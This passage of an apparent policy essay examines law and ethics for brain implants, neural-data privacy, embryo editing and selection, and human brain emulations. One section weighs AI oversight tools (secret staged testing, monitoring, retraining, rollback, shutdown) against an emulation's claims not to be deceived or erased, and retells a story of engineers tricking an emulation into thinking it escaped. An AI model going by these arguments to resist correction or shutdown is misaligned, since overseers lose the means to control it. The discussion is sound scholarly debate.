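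Faster thinking may not count as a benefit to the health of someone who is already well. The law's wording does not completely rule out such an implant, because the FDA has approved devices that don't cure anything, including silicone implants for breast enlargement in 2006. But the benefit would have to justify brain surgery.

Healthy people might get implants without any such trial. Once the FDA has approved a device for one use, American doctors can generally use it for others, although the manufacturer may not promote those uses. Doctors used Botox to smooth wrinkles for years before the FDA approved it for that purpose in 2002. Brain surgery is far riskier, and fear of lawsuits would deter most surgeons, but a few willing ones would be enough to start the practice.

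In the EU, a manufacturer takes its evidence to a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 mainly covers products with a medical purpose. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold equipment for recording electrical signals from the brain and other organs. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that this equipment was not a medical device because BioSemi did not intend it for medical use. By the same reasoning, an implant that only read a healthy person's brain might not be a medical device either, though ordinary product-safety law would still apply.

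The 2017 regulation also covers some listed products that have no medical purpose. One entry is brain-stimulation equipment whose currents or fields "penetrate the cranium". That clearly includes a headset that sends current through the skull, but it may not include an implant whose current starts inside the skull. If it does, the manufacturer would have to show that the implant worked as intended and was acceptably safe, but not that it had a clinical benefit. Europe would then have a clearer legal path than the United States for implants that stimulate healthy brains, and possibly no device rules for implants that only record from them.

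The European Institute of Bioethics, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, urges the EU to distinguish between therapeutic and enhancing techniques in its laws. The distinction is easy to draw for an implant that lets a paralyzed person move a cursor, but hard for Ruth's memory program. If a stroke leaves her struggling to find names and the program restores her old ability, that is treatment. But a software update could then make her better at names than she ever was, using the same electrodes. Regulators could require a new review for the update, but they would have to decide whether to compare her with her younger self, other people her age, or an average adult.

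### Laws on neural data

At least six US states protect neural data, which is roughly information obtained by measuring the nervous system. Their definitions differ, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* explains how for the first four states.

| State | Notable feature | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Covers only data used to identify people | August 2024 |
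| California | Makes neural data "sensitive personal information" | January 2025 |
| Montana | Requires express consent for collection, marketing and research use | October 2025 |
| Connecticut | Restricts sale and targeted advertising without consent | July 2026 |
| Delaware | Also covers some inferences from other data | January 2027 |
| Vermont | Reaches companies with neural data from as few as 3,000 consumers | January 2028 |

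Colorado's law covers neural data only when it is used for identification, which leaves a large gap, because a company could study what a known customer was thinking without using the data to identify her. Connecticut lawmakers left that limit out, as Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) noted while the bill was pending. California's governor signed its law in September 2024, after both houses passed it with no votes against, according to Collins's *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026). Montana's law is the most extensive of the first four, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), though it excludes non-neural information that companies derive from the physical effects of brain activity.

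Vermont's new privacy law counts as neural data whatever a company learns by measuring activity in a person's brain or spinal cord. This covers both implants and headsets, as Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) points out, but the law exempts health information that federal law already protects. Patients with implants may therefore depend on medical privacy rules, while people with consumer headsets depend on the Vermont law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* reports that the law takes effect in 2028.

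Definitions like Vermont's would protect less of Ruth's mind as more of it became artificial. A recording of her neurons is neural data, but when a program in a data centre works through an argument for her, its records describe the activity of chips, not of her nervous system. Once the program did 99% of her computing, most records of her thinking might fall outside the definition. Other privacy rules could still apply, since the records would be about an identifiable person. Delaware's law might also help. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), it covers inferences "used to reveal or identify" a sensitive category.

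Vermont has gone further on paper. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed in May 2026, recognises a right to protection from "unauthorized neurotechnological alterations in mental functions critical to personality" and a right to change one's mind about neurotechnology. The act contains no penalties for violating these rights, and it leaves the definitions to an advisory council that must report by 15 January 2027. Ruth authorised every step by which her program took over her judgement, so a right against unauthorised changes might not help her.

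The federal government has no equivalent law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that collect or share neural data unfairly or deceptively, but it cannot directly regulate medical devices, which the FDA oversees, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. The *MIND Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the FTC $10 million and a year to study what further powers the government needs. The FTC would also have to recommend uses to prohibit even when the person consents, and ways to support people who still have implants after the trial that provided them ends. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview*.

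### Chile, the United Nations and China

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that its laws especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court applied the amendment in a case about a consumer headset made by the American company Emotiv. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, had bought the headset and found that he could not export his brain recordings without a paid account. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told Chilean authorities to examine how the company sold the device. A constitutional right to mental privacy can therefore lead to enforceable orders, though this case concerned a headset that detects faint signals through the scalp rather than an implant.

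UNESCO's member states adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in Samarkand on 11 November 2025 (Debnath, 2026, *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy*). The recommendation is not binding. The draft *Recommendation on the Ethics of neurotechnology* (UNESCO, 2025) asks states to give effect to its principles through "whatever legislative or other measures may be required", so each government decides how much to do. UNESCO also advises against non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology in children and young people, whose brains are still developing.

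In October 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that governments might one day use neurotechnology to read or alter people's thoughts. He recommended requiring explicit consent for its use in criminal justice, according to Moens in *UN warns against technology used to read citizens’ minds*. Police in India have used brain-wave tests on suspects for two decades, although the science behind them is weak and courts do not admit the results as evidence. A government may likewise rely on implants before anyone has shown that they work.

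A 2021 round table that the Council of Europe held with the OECD concluded that developing new rights might be premature. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argues in *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, September 2026) that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an aim when companies are combining devices, cloud services and AI models into systems that read and influence people continuously. Ruth, for example, might consent to every use of her recordings and still depend on one supplier for most of her thinking.

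China treats brain-computer interfaces mainly as an industry to build. In 2025 seven government bodies published a plan that aims for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The national health insurance agency also set categories for what hospitals may charge to implant and remove the devices. Research ethics guidelines from 2024 favour restoring lost abilities but allow some enhancement under strict supervision. The guidelines don't have the force of a statute, so a Chinese company that wanted to enhance healthy people would depend heavily on what regulators decided at the time.

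### Editing embryos and choosing them

Congress blocks heritable gene editing in the United States through a condition on the FDA's funding. Normally, a company that wants to test a new drug or biological product on people applies to the FDA and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, the annual spending law has forbidden the FDA to acknowledge an application to test an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The law treats the application as not received, so the 30-day period doesn't start.

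The condition expires unless Congress renews it each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, but the full committee restored it a few weeks later. NPR reports that Origin Genomics, the embryo-editing company, hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift it. The condition does not stop privately funded laboratories from editing embryos that nobody will implant. It also might not cover embryos from repeated selection, because technicians would only be recombining natural variants. In that case the FDA could review the application, though it would probably still claim authority over eggs grown from stem cells in a laboratory.

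Many other countries ban heritable editing. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permitted it. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which around thirty states have ratified, allows changes to the human genome only if they are not intended to alter the genome of any descendants. After He Jiankui's experiment, China amended its criminal law to make implanting an edited embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison.

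Some scientists want a worldwide pause as well. In 2019 Lander and colleagues called for a fixed-term moratorium, perhaps five years long, after which each country could decide for itself. In May 2025 three organisations that represent the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium. These proposals rely on countries to restrain their own clinics, and a ban in 75 countries would do little to stop a rich couple who could travel to a country without one. The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she fears such "genome-editing tourism".

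The law on selecting embryos is far less uniform. No US federal law stops a clinic from ranking embryos by predicted IQ, and nobody has to approve the predictions first. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate laboratories' in-house tests as medical devices, but a federal court struck it down in March 2025. In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act lets clinics test embryos only for listed purposes, such as avoiding a serious inherited illness. Selecting for intelligence is not on the list, so a British clinic may not use predicted IQ to choose an embryo.

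British clinics may not select embryos by their genetic scores, but some couples have found a way round this. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that patients were using data-protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data from clinics, then sending it to Herasight in the United States for scoring. A patient who knows the scores can ask the clinic for a particular embryo without giving a reason.

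### A fly anyone can download

The U.S. Senate's MIND Act is again the nearest thing to an official text on brain models. It would have the FTC recommend "standards for computational models of the brain" and separate consent for using people's neural data to develop or run them. An emulation is a computational model of a brain, but the bill defines neural data as information from measuring the nervous system's "activity", and a scan of a preserved brain measures its structure. Even if Congress passed the bill and adopted everything the FTC proposed, the consent rule might not cover using such a scan to build an emulation.

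The map of the male fruit fly's nervous system is open to everyone, and within weeks of its publication hobbyists had put versions of it into Minecraft, Doom and trading bots, according to *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026). The programmer who made the Minecraft version downloaded the wiring, dropped connections with fewer than five synapses, and gave each neuron a simple rule for firing, much as Shiu and colleagues had. The resulting model has 176,422 neurons and about 6.3 million connections. Its wiring compresses to about 23 megabytes, and every copy of the game modification includes the whole file.

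Pinheiro adds that the Janelia research campus, which distributes the map, uses a CC-BY licence. Anyone who gives credit may copy, alter or sell the material, and the owner cannot withdraw the licence from people who follow its terms. Nobody needed a permit or an ethics review to put the fly in a game. US animal-welfare law does not protect living flies either, and it excludes mice bred for research, so there is no obvious rule to extend to an emulated mouse.

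This freedom is mostly harmless while the subject is a fly, and it lets scientists check one another's work. A human emulation would need over a hundred million times as much storage as the compressed fly data, so hobbyists could not run one at home, but they could still share parts of it, and companies could run all of it. Copyright would probably not protect Ruth's connectome in the United States, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that copyright does not cover facts, however much work it takes to collect them.

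Other laws would govern how technicians made the scan. Americans can donate their bodies to research, so a laboratory could lawfully preserve and slice Ruth's brain after her death if she had agreed. Doing so while she was alive would legally count as killing her, and in most places her consent would be no defence to homicide. Once she was legally dead, the EU's data-protection regulation would no longer cover her data, although member states may make their own rules for dead people's data. US medical privacy rules would protect her records for fifty years after death, but they bind only certain organisations, such as hospitals and insurers, so an emulation company might not be covered by either the EU or the US rules.

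### Would an emulation be an AI system?

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention emulations but could apply to one. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines an AI system, in part, as one that runs on machines, has some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break this definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

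| Element | Would an emulation of Ruth meet it? |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes, because it runs on chips |
| Some autonomy | Yes, because nobody specifies what it will say |
| May adapt after deployment | It would if it could learn, but this element is optional |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Probably, because observers can deduce implicit ones from behaviour |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Uncertain |
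| Outputs such as content or decisions | Yes |
| Outputs can influence their surroundings | Yes |

The uncertain element, inference, matters because the Commission regards it as what separates AI from other software. The Commission looks at whether developers built the system using machine learning or reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded. An emulation company could argue that it used neither to make Ruth's mind. It measured her brain, put the measurements into equations from biology and ran them, much as meteorologists run a weather model. The guidelines exclude physics-based simulations even when machine learning estimates some of the numbers that go into them.

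The argument is probably wrong. The Commission excludes such simulations because they have a limited ability to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. An emulation that could hold a conversation and plan a holiday could do far more than that. The Commission also excludes software that follows rules "defined solely by natural persons", but nobody wrote the rules Ruth uses to make decisions. If her emulation learned from its conversations, it would be deriving new behaviour from data, as machine learning does.

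The company's case would weaken with every gap in the copy that engineers filled by training, since those parts would be machine learning by any definition. The less faithful the copy, the more clearly the Act would cover it. That is a fairly sensible result for safety, though the drafters probably didn't plan it.

Under the guidelines, "biological or organic systems" can also count as machine-based if they provide computing capacity. This might cover a computer built from lab-grown neurons. Ruth's own brain would not count as an AI system, because nobody designed it.

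If an emulation counted as an AI system, the Act would treat it as a product. Its maker would be the provider, and a recall could include "disabling the use" of the emulation. The Act imposes few or no duties for most AI systems and exempts research done before a system goes on the market, so a laboratory could run an emulation for years without having to follow these rules. A company that hired one out to screen job applicants would face the rules for high-risk AI in employment, which don't apply to human recruiters.

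### An implant with a general-purpose model inside

The Act applies more easily to Ruth's implant, because the implant connects her brain to an ordinary AI program. That program would probably contain a general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The company that made the model would have to document it. The implant maker would be a "downstream provider", meaning one that builds a system around a model.

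An implant that uses AI is high-risk under the EU's AI Act if it falls under the EU's device rules and needs an outside assessment, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. A medical brain implant with AI would meet both conditions, so its maker would have to manage risks, keep records and let a person oversee the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed these duties for AI inside regulated products. They now begin on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

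A read-only implant for healthy people might not be a medical device, in which case it could escape this category. It could still be high-risk as an emotion recognition system, which the Act defines as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Such systems are high-risk, with a few exceptions. Read literally, the definition covers a decoder that works out where someone intends to move a cursor. The drafters were probably thinking of software that reads faces, since the Act's introduction gives examples such as sadness, anger and amusement.

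The Act's rule on human oversight relies on a person being able to stand apart from a system, notice its mistakes and override them, which Ruth could not reliably do once the program helped her check its advice. The Act also defines a "deployer" as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. If Ruth were self-employed, she would be the deployer of most of her own mind when using it for work, but not for personal activities. If she had an employer, the employer might be the deployer instead.

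One provision of the Act that is already in force could protect her. It bans AI that uses subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The Act's introduction mentions "machine-brain interfaces" as one possible means of doing this. The ban would likely cover a program that planted a false memory to sell her something expensive. It probably would not cover one that slowly took over her decisions while she grew richer, because both manipulation and harm would be hard to prove.

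US state laws on frontier AI address much larger dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. If the model in Ruth's implant were large enough, its developer would have these duties wherever people used it, but none of the duties is specific to implants, and harm to one user's judgement would be far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

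An emulation would fit these laws badly, because they cover models that someone trained on "a broad data set", and Ruth learned what she knows by living. Thresholds for computing power also assume that training comes first and use comes later, whereas an emulation with working synapses would learn for as long as it ran. The efficient version needs about $3.2\times10^{17}$ operations a second, so in one year at normal speed it would use

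$$3.2\times10^{17} \times 3.15\times10^{7} \approx 1.0\times10^{25}$$

operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$. If regulators counted everything an emulation did while learning, Ruth's would reach that figure after about a year and California's after about ten, even if she spent the time reading novels. If they counted only training before release, her total might be close to zero.

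Two state laws could matter more to an emulation than any of these. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred the recognition of artificial intelligence as a legal person. Neither legislature was thinking of emulations of people, but if courts there decided that Ruth's emulation was artificial intelligence, it could not be a legal person in either state, however much of her it had kept.

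## What must be decided when a mind is both a person and a machine?

Whether an emulation is a person or a product also affects what engineers may do to keep it from causing harm. If a company suspects that an AI system has bad goals, it can test the system in secret, read its internal records, retrain it, restore last week's version or switch it off. Doing the same things to Ruth would amount to deception, surveillance, brainwashing and perhaps killing.

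This conflict is hard to escape, because people would trust an emulation of Ruth only if it was a faithful copy of her. A faithful copy would probably have her decency, but also her claim not to be deceived or erased. A copy crude enough to lack that claim would not be faithful enough to trust.

### Five safety tools

In the table, an enhanced human is someone who grew from a selected or edited embryo, and a joined human is someone like Ruth, with a living brain and an AI program. The last column assumes that the emulation is accurate and conscious.

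| Tool | Enhanced human | Human joined to an AI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Possible through exams and interviews. Permissible with consent | Possible for the program alone or for the pair. Permissible, but testing the pair needs her consent | Possible thousands of times in staged worlds. Permissible only if she agreed to staged tests |
| Monitoring | Possible for behaviour but not thoughts. Permissible within ordinary privacy limits | Possible for the program and some brain signals. Permissible for the program's faults, but not for her thoughts without consent | Possible for all her brain activity. Permissible with consent or something like a search warrant |
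| Retraining | Possible only by teaching and persuasion. Permissible | Possible for the program. Permissible with her consent | Possible by direct editing. Impermissible without free consent |
| Rollback | Impossible | Possible for the program. Permissible with her consent, or briefly in an emergency | Possible. Permissible with consent, but otherwise a forced loss of memory |
| Shutdown | Possible only by killing. Impermissible | Possible for the program. Permissible in an emergency if her brain can cope alone | Possible. Pausing is sometimes permissible, but deletion is probably killing |

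Switching off an emulation is reversible if someone keeps the file. A paused emulation feels nothing, and could resume years later in the middle of a sentence. If disks cost $20 a terabyte, storing the 3 petabytes that hold one human mind would cost about $60,000, the same as running that mind for three hours at $20,000 an hour. A company that could pause an emulation would therefore have almost no financial reason to delete it. Long pauses would still do harm, since Ruth's brother might die during one. Courts could treat pausing like detention, allowing a few days on suspicion and demanding strong evidence for anything longer.

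If engineers restore an emulated person from this morning's backup, she loses an afternoon of memories. Anders Sandberg, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", because a backup keeps all but the latest memories. Patients accept something similar when a sedative makes them forget a medical procedure. But if an emulation's values have drifted over many small edits, engineers might have to go back ten years, which would erase much of the person she has become. Rollback therefore does the most harm when it is used to correct slow drift, which is also the fault that tests are most likely to miss.

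An emulation can't consent to each secret test, because the tests work only if she doesn't recognise them. But she could agree in advance to certain kinds of unannounced tests, as airport screeners accept that some of the weapons in luggage are planted to test them. She might reasonably accept a fake bribe but refuse to let anyone stage her brother's death. Testers would then have to wait until she lost someone to learn how she behaves in grief.

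Monitoring has a more promising solution. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest a digital inspector that has full access to a computer, reports whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of the inspection. No one else would learn Ruth's private thoughts, provided that the inspector reported only what the law allowed. But a government that wanted to find dissenters could have the same inspector report them too.

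Retraining is the tool people have most reason to fear, because whoever uses it decides which values need correcting. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of homosexual acts, and he accepted hormone treatment to avoid prison. His judges presumably thought they were being kind. An emulation who had committed a violent crime might likewise choose to be edited rather than confined for fifty years, but that choice would not be very free.

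For a joined human, the answers change as the program does more of her thinking. Switching off Ruth's program when it only finds names is like taking away her glasses, but once it does 99% of her computing, a product recall would disable her as severely as a stroke. Regulators who wanted to keep the power to recall such programs would first have to make sure a replacement was ready.

### Could she agree to it beforehand?

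Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate the conflict with a story about Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is incoherent at first, so engineers adjust her by trial and error until she thinks clearly. The engineers then deceive her into believing she has escaped, erase her memory when she makes a bad choice, and repeatedly make her anxious about unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They do not claim that safe and ethical development is impossible, but they want developers to wait until they can answer these charges.

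Bradley and Saad argue that the company could not excuse harming Emma by giving her enough pleasure to make up for it. Following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, they compare this to someone who punches a colleague and offers as an excuse that he once helped her get a pay rise. Many early versions of Emma would also be gone before any compensation arrived. The company might also argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad respond that this excuse is partly self-fulfilling, because every company that acts on it makes the race worse for the others.

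The story exaggerates the likely scale. Emma experiences about ten million years during one stage of testing that takes less than two calendar years. A single emulation running at five times normal speed would need two million calendar years to experience that much. But a few months of the same treatment would still be a serious wrong.

An advantage of starting with existing people is that they can consent beforehand. Ruth is an adult before anybody scans her, so she can read the plan, object to parts of it and refuse, whereas Emma can consent only after the process that creates her. Ruth's consent would largely answer the charges of wrongful creation and surveillance. Paying her would help with exploitation, and letting her vote would deal with disenfranchisement.

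Her consent has limits, however. People in medical research can normally withdraw at any time, but an emulation who withdrew from safety testing might be exactly the one to worry about. One solution is to let her leave the tests but still not let her copy herself or run faster. A deeper problem is that, on some theories of identity, the emulation is a new person, so Ruth has consented on someone else's behalf. Parents can consent for their children, but not to everything. The copies that came out damaged would also suffer most from the agreement, and they would remember making it.

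Bradley and Saad compare destroying Emma as a precaution with assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could lead to a catastrophe. They add that her makers can't plead self-defence against a danger they created. Their argument is persuasive against destroying her but less so against confining her, because societies do sometimes confine innocent people who are dangerous. New York's health authorities held Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without symptoms, for about 26 years in total. Many people now think the authorities treated her too harshly, but few think they should have let her keep cooking for strangers. If an emulation needs similar limits, she is owed comfortable conditions, regular reviews and compensation. In a related proposal, Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of AI systems that society has to restrict, so that those systems can receive benefits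 once the danger has passed.

### When nobody knows whether it can suffer

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if two beings deserve different treatment, some relevant difference between them must explain it, and that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way. An accurate emulation of Ruth looks like an obvious candidate, though anyone who thinks consciousness requires living cells can reply that the emulation lacks a relevant feature, experience. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral status requires consciousness, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong call these debates "far from settled".

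Researchers will have to decide how to treat emulated animals long before philosophers agree. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging them by analogy with the living animal. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he thinks we should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, a painful experiment on an emulated mouse would need as strong a reason as one on a living mouse.

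The rule is easy to follow for animals. Hobbyists who put an emulated fly brain into a video game need worry no more than people who keep flies in a jar, and scientists who emulate a mouse can often switch off its pain circuits. The main drawback is that emulation becomes somewhat less appealing as a harmless substitute for animal experiments. Suppose a laboratory replaces a painful experiment on 10 living mice with 1,000 runs of an emulated one. If an emulation that can feel would suffer as much in each run as a living mouse, the switch reduces expected suffering only when the chance that the emulation feels anything is below 1%, and few people could honestly claim to be that sure it feels nothing.

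The rule is much more expensive to follow for human emulations. Early ones may be confused or psychotic, as Emma was. Sandberg reasons that if it would be wrong to end life support for a human patient in the same condition, it is wrong to shut down the emulation. He warns that this could leave researchers with many "patients" who need a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. At $20,000 an hour, keeping one running would cost about $175 million a year.

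Pausing these patients would cost far less, leave open the possibility of repair, and be kinder than letting a mind in distress continue. But Sandberg asks in Gizmodo whether we would store such a mind indefinitely, and it is hard to say how that would help anyone. Doctors sometimes withdraw treatment from human patients who will never recover, and a similar rule might eventually allow deletion.

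Speed raises a similar problem. Gizmodo mentions a possible right to run in real time, so that an emulation can take part in ordinary society. At the speed of the 2024 simulation in China, one day of experience would take four months, and Ruth's brother would age about ten years for every month she experienced. A laboratory that can't run a human emulation at normal speed should probably not start one.

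A rule of caution can also do harm if emulations feel nothing. Money spent on keeping them comfortable would be money that living patients didn't get, and their votes would dilute the votes of people with real interests. Caution therefore supports protecting emulations from torture more strongly than it supports giving them an equal share of everything, because if they feel nothing, protecting them from torture would do little harm, while giving them equal shares could do a great deal.

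### A thousand Ruths before an election

Suppose a technician scans Ruth's brain, destroying it, and the resulting emulation is a legal person with a vote. The week before a close mayoral election, she makes a thousand copies of herself. All 1,001 remember growing up in the town, and none has a better claim than the others to be the original. Running each copy for the five minutes it might take to vote would cost about $1,700 at today's chip prices. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, it would cost less than $2, and rich candidates could buy elections with copies of their supporters.

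In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call such copies "voting-clones" and suggest that whoever makes them might have to share their own voting power with them. If Ruth made 1,000 copies, she and each copy would have 1/1,001 of a vote. That is fair in the first week, when they agree about nearly everything. But after twenty years one might be a teacher and another a landlord, and it would be odd for each to still have only 1/1,001 of a vote.

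Each copy's vote could instead grow with age until she had a full vote after eighteen years, the same wait a child has. The law would have to specify calendar years, because an emulation running at five times normal speed would live through eighteen years in less than four. A political party could still start making copies eighteen years ahead, so the law would also have to limit copying. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the making of such minds. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies. This would remove the incentive to make them, but it would penalise the copies for something their maker did.

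Ownership of the house is easier to settle, because Ruth can decide it before copying herself. If she does nothing and the house is worth $300,000, an equal division would give Ruth and each of her 1,000 copies about $300. She could instead agree that a lottery will pick one owner. Every copy would remember agreeing to this, which makes it fairer than most inheritances, but 1,000 of them would have nowhere to live. Shulman and Bostrom therefore mention requiring anyone who creates a new mind to deposit a bond that covers its needs. Even at a thousandth of today's running costs, a year's bond for a thousand copies would be about $175 million. Ruth couldn't afford that, but it wouldn't deter a company that expected the copies to earn more than they cost.

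Now suppose Ruth committed a fraud before she copied herself. All 1,001 remember doing it. If the court jails only one, copying becomes a way to escape punishment, since each faces less than a 0.1% chance of prison. If it gives all of them five years, they will serve 5,005 years in total for one fraud. Bostrom and Shulman point out that we already hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and suggest that related copies may share responsibility similarly. This works well for compensation, which the copies can divide between them. Jailing all of them seems harsh but defensible, because each is as closely connected to the fraud as a single Ruth would have been, and she could have avoided the extra 5,000 years by not making copies.

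If one copy commits a fraud after the copying, the others are no more guilty than a criminal's twin, unless they planned it together. Proving which copy did it could be hard. In 2009 the authorities in Berlin released identical twins suspected of a jewel robbery, because DNA from the scene matched both and nothing showed which of them had been there. A thousand copies with the same passwords, habits and writing style would be even harder to tell apart, so courts would depend on tamper-proof records of which copy was running where. Punishment might also fail to deter copies who don't mind ending while the others continue. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming sanctions at the goals of such a group, or at whoever created it.

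*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that some of the propositions are too conservative and too anthropomorphic, and likens them to an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that overlooks how poorly its basic categories now fit. The criticism has some merit, because votes, houses and prison sentences all assume that each person is a single individual who stays separate from others. But it applies better to minds that engineers design from scratch than to a thousand copies of Ruth, who would each remember voting and want the house.

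The rules need to exist before large groups of copies do, because afterwards the copies may have enough votes to choose the rules themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise lists the rights of digital beings among the areas where work on institutions should begin early.

### Who controls the artificial part?

Joined humans and emulations both depend on equipment that somebody else may own. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, borrows a definition on which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish that only he can provide and that he can withhold as he pleases. Chomanski then imagines a child who can live only with an implant controlled by a man who can use it to change her personality or kill her. He thinks creating such a child would be acceptable if everyone were perfectly just, but that in our world whether it is acceptable depends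 on whether institutions can stop the man from abusing his power.

Companies have already abandoned people with much simpler implants. More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, a retinal implant from the Californian company Second Sight that gave some of them a rough form of vision. The company stopped making it in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year, as Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported for IEEE Spectrum in 2022. Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user, got no help from Second Sight when his external processor broke. Another user, Ross Doerr, needed a scan for a possible brain tumour but couldn't get the company to tell him whether an MRI was safe with the implant.

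Autonomic Technologies, which made a stimulator for cluster headaches, collapsed in 2019 and left more than 700 users without support. One of them, an electrical engineer named Markus Möllmann-Bohle, kept his stimulator working by repairing it himself, according to a 2022 report by Liam Drew in Nature. Few users could do that, and none could repair a program that ran in a company's data centre.

Rita Leggett's case is closer to Ruth's. Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed, even though she and her husband had tried to buy it. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook described in 2023 how she had come to feel that she and the device were one. The implant only read signals from her brain and did none of her thinking. If losing it felt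 to Leggett like losing part of herself, losing a program that held most of her memories would presumably be far worse for Ruth.

Three kinds of control need separate rules. A supplier must be able to fix security holes in Ruth's program quickly, because an attacker could reach her brain through them. It should not be able to use the same power to change how the program advises her. She could try a change to the program's advice for a month and go back to the old version if she disliked it, although by then the new advice might have persuaded her that she liked it.

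Charging by use is a problem because Ruth cannot use less of her own mind when the price rises. Many places stop electricity companies from cutting off customers who rely on medical equipment at home, and a similar rule could guarantee her a basic level of service while she disputed a bill. Nobody should be able to switch the program off to collect a debt. An emergency shutdown might be justified if the program was harming her or other people, but an independent court should review it within days.

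None of this helps if the supplier goes bankrupt. Before companies sold anything that did a person's thinking, regulators could make them deposit the software with a third party and pay into a fund for its maintenance. Somebody would still need to understand the software. Common technical standards would let another company take over, but Ruth's stored memories would be easier to transfer than the way her program reasoned about them.

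Emulations have an advantage here because they can move. Chomanski suggests letting them choose between competing protection companies, or even countries, so that somebody always has a financial reason to treat them well. But whenever an emulation moved, the old host would have to delete its copy, and proving that no copy remains is very hard. An emulation who has no income, or whose owner never lets her contact anyone, could not switch protectors. So competition would help emulations who were already fairly free, but the others would need inspectors.

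Sandberg proposes that emulations own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. Chomanski objects that the officials who enforced such protections would be as fallible as the people they policed. But fallible officials enforce every law, and we still have laws against kidnapping. Most emulations couldn't afford to own their hardware, since 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million. They would have to rent, and would need at least the protection from sudden eviction that tenants have. Stealing a copy of an emulation, which Bostrom and Shulman compare to kidnapping and human trafficking, would also need a much heavier penalty than software piracy carries now.

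### People who say no

Whether someone who doesn't want an implant can live well without one depends partly on whether others may require it. If an implant only helps an applicant beat other applicants, the law could forbid employers to ask for one without much loss to anybody else. A requirement is harder to oppose if the implant protects other people. Suppose surgeons with implants make half as many fatal mistakes as surgeons without them. Patients would have a good reason to prefer surgeons with implants, and a hospital that kept hiring surgeons without them would be accepting avoidable deaths. It could offer those surgeons other work or early retirement, but it is difficult to argue that they have a right to go on operating.

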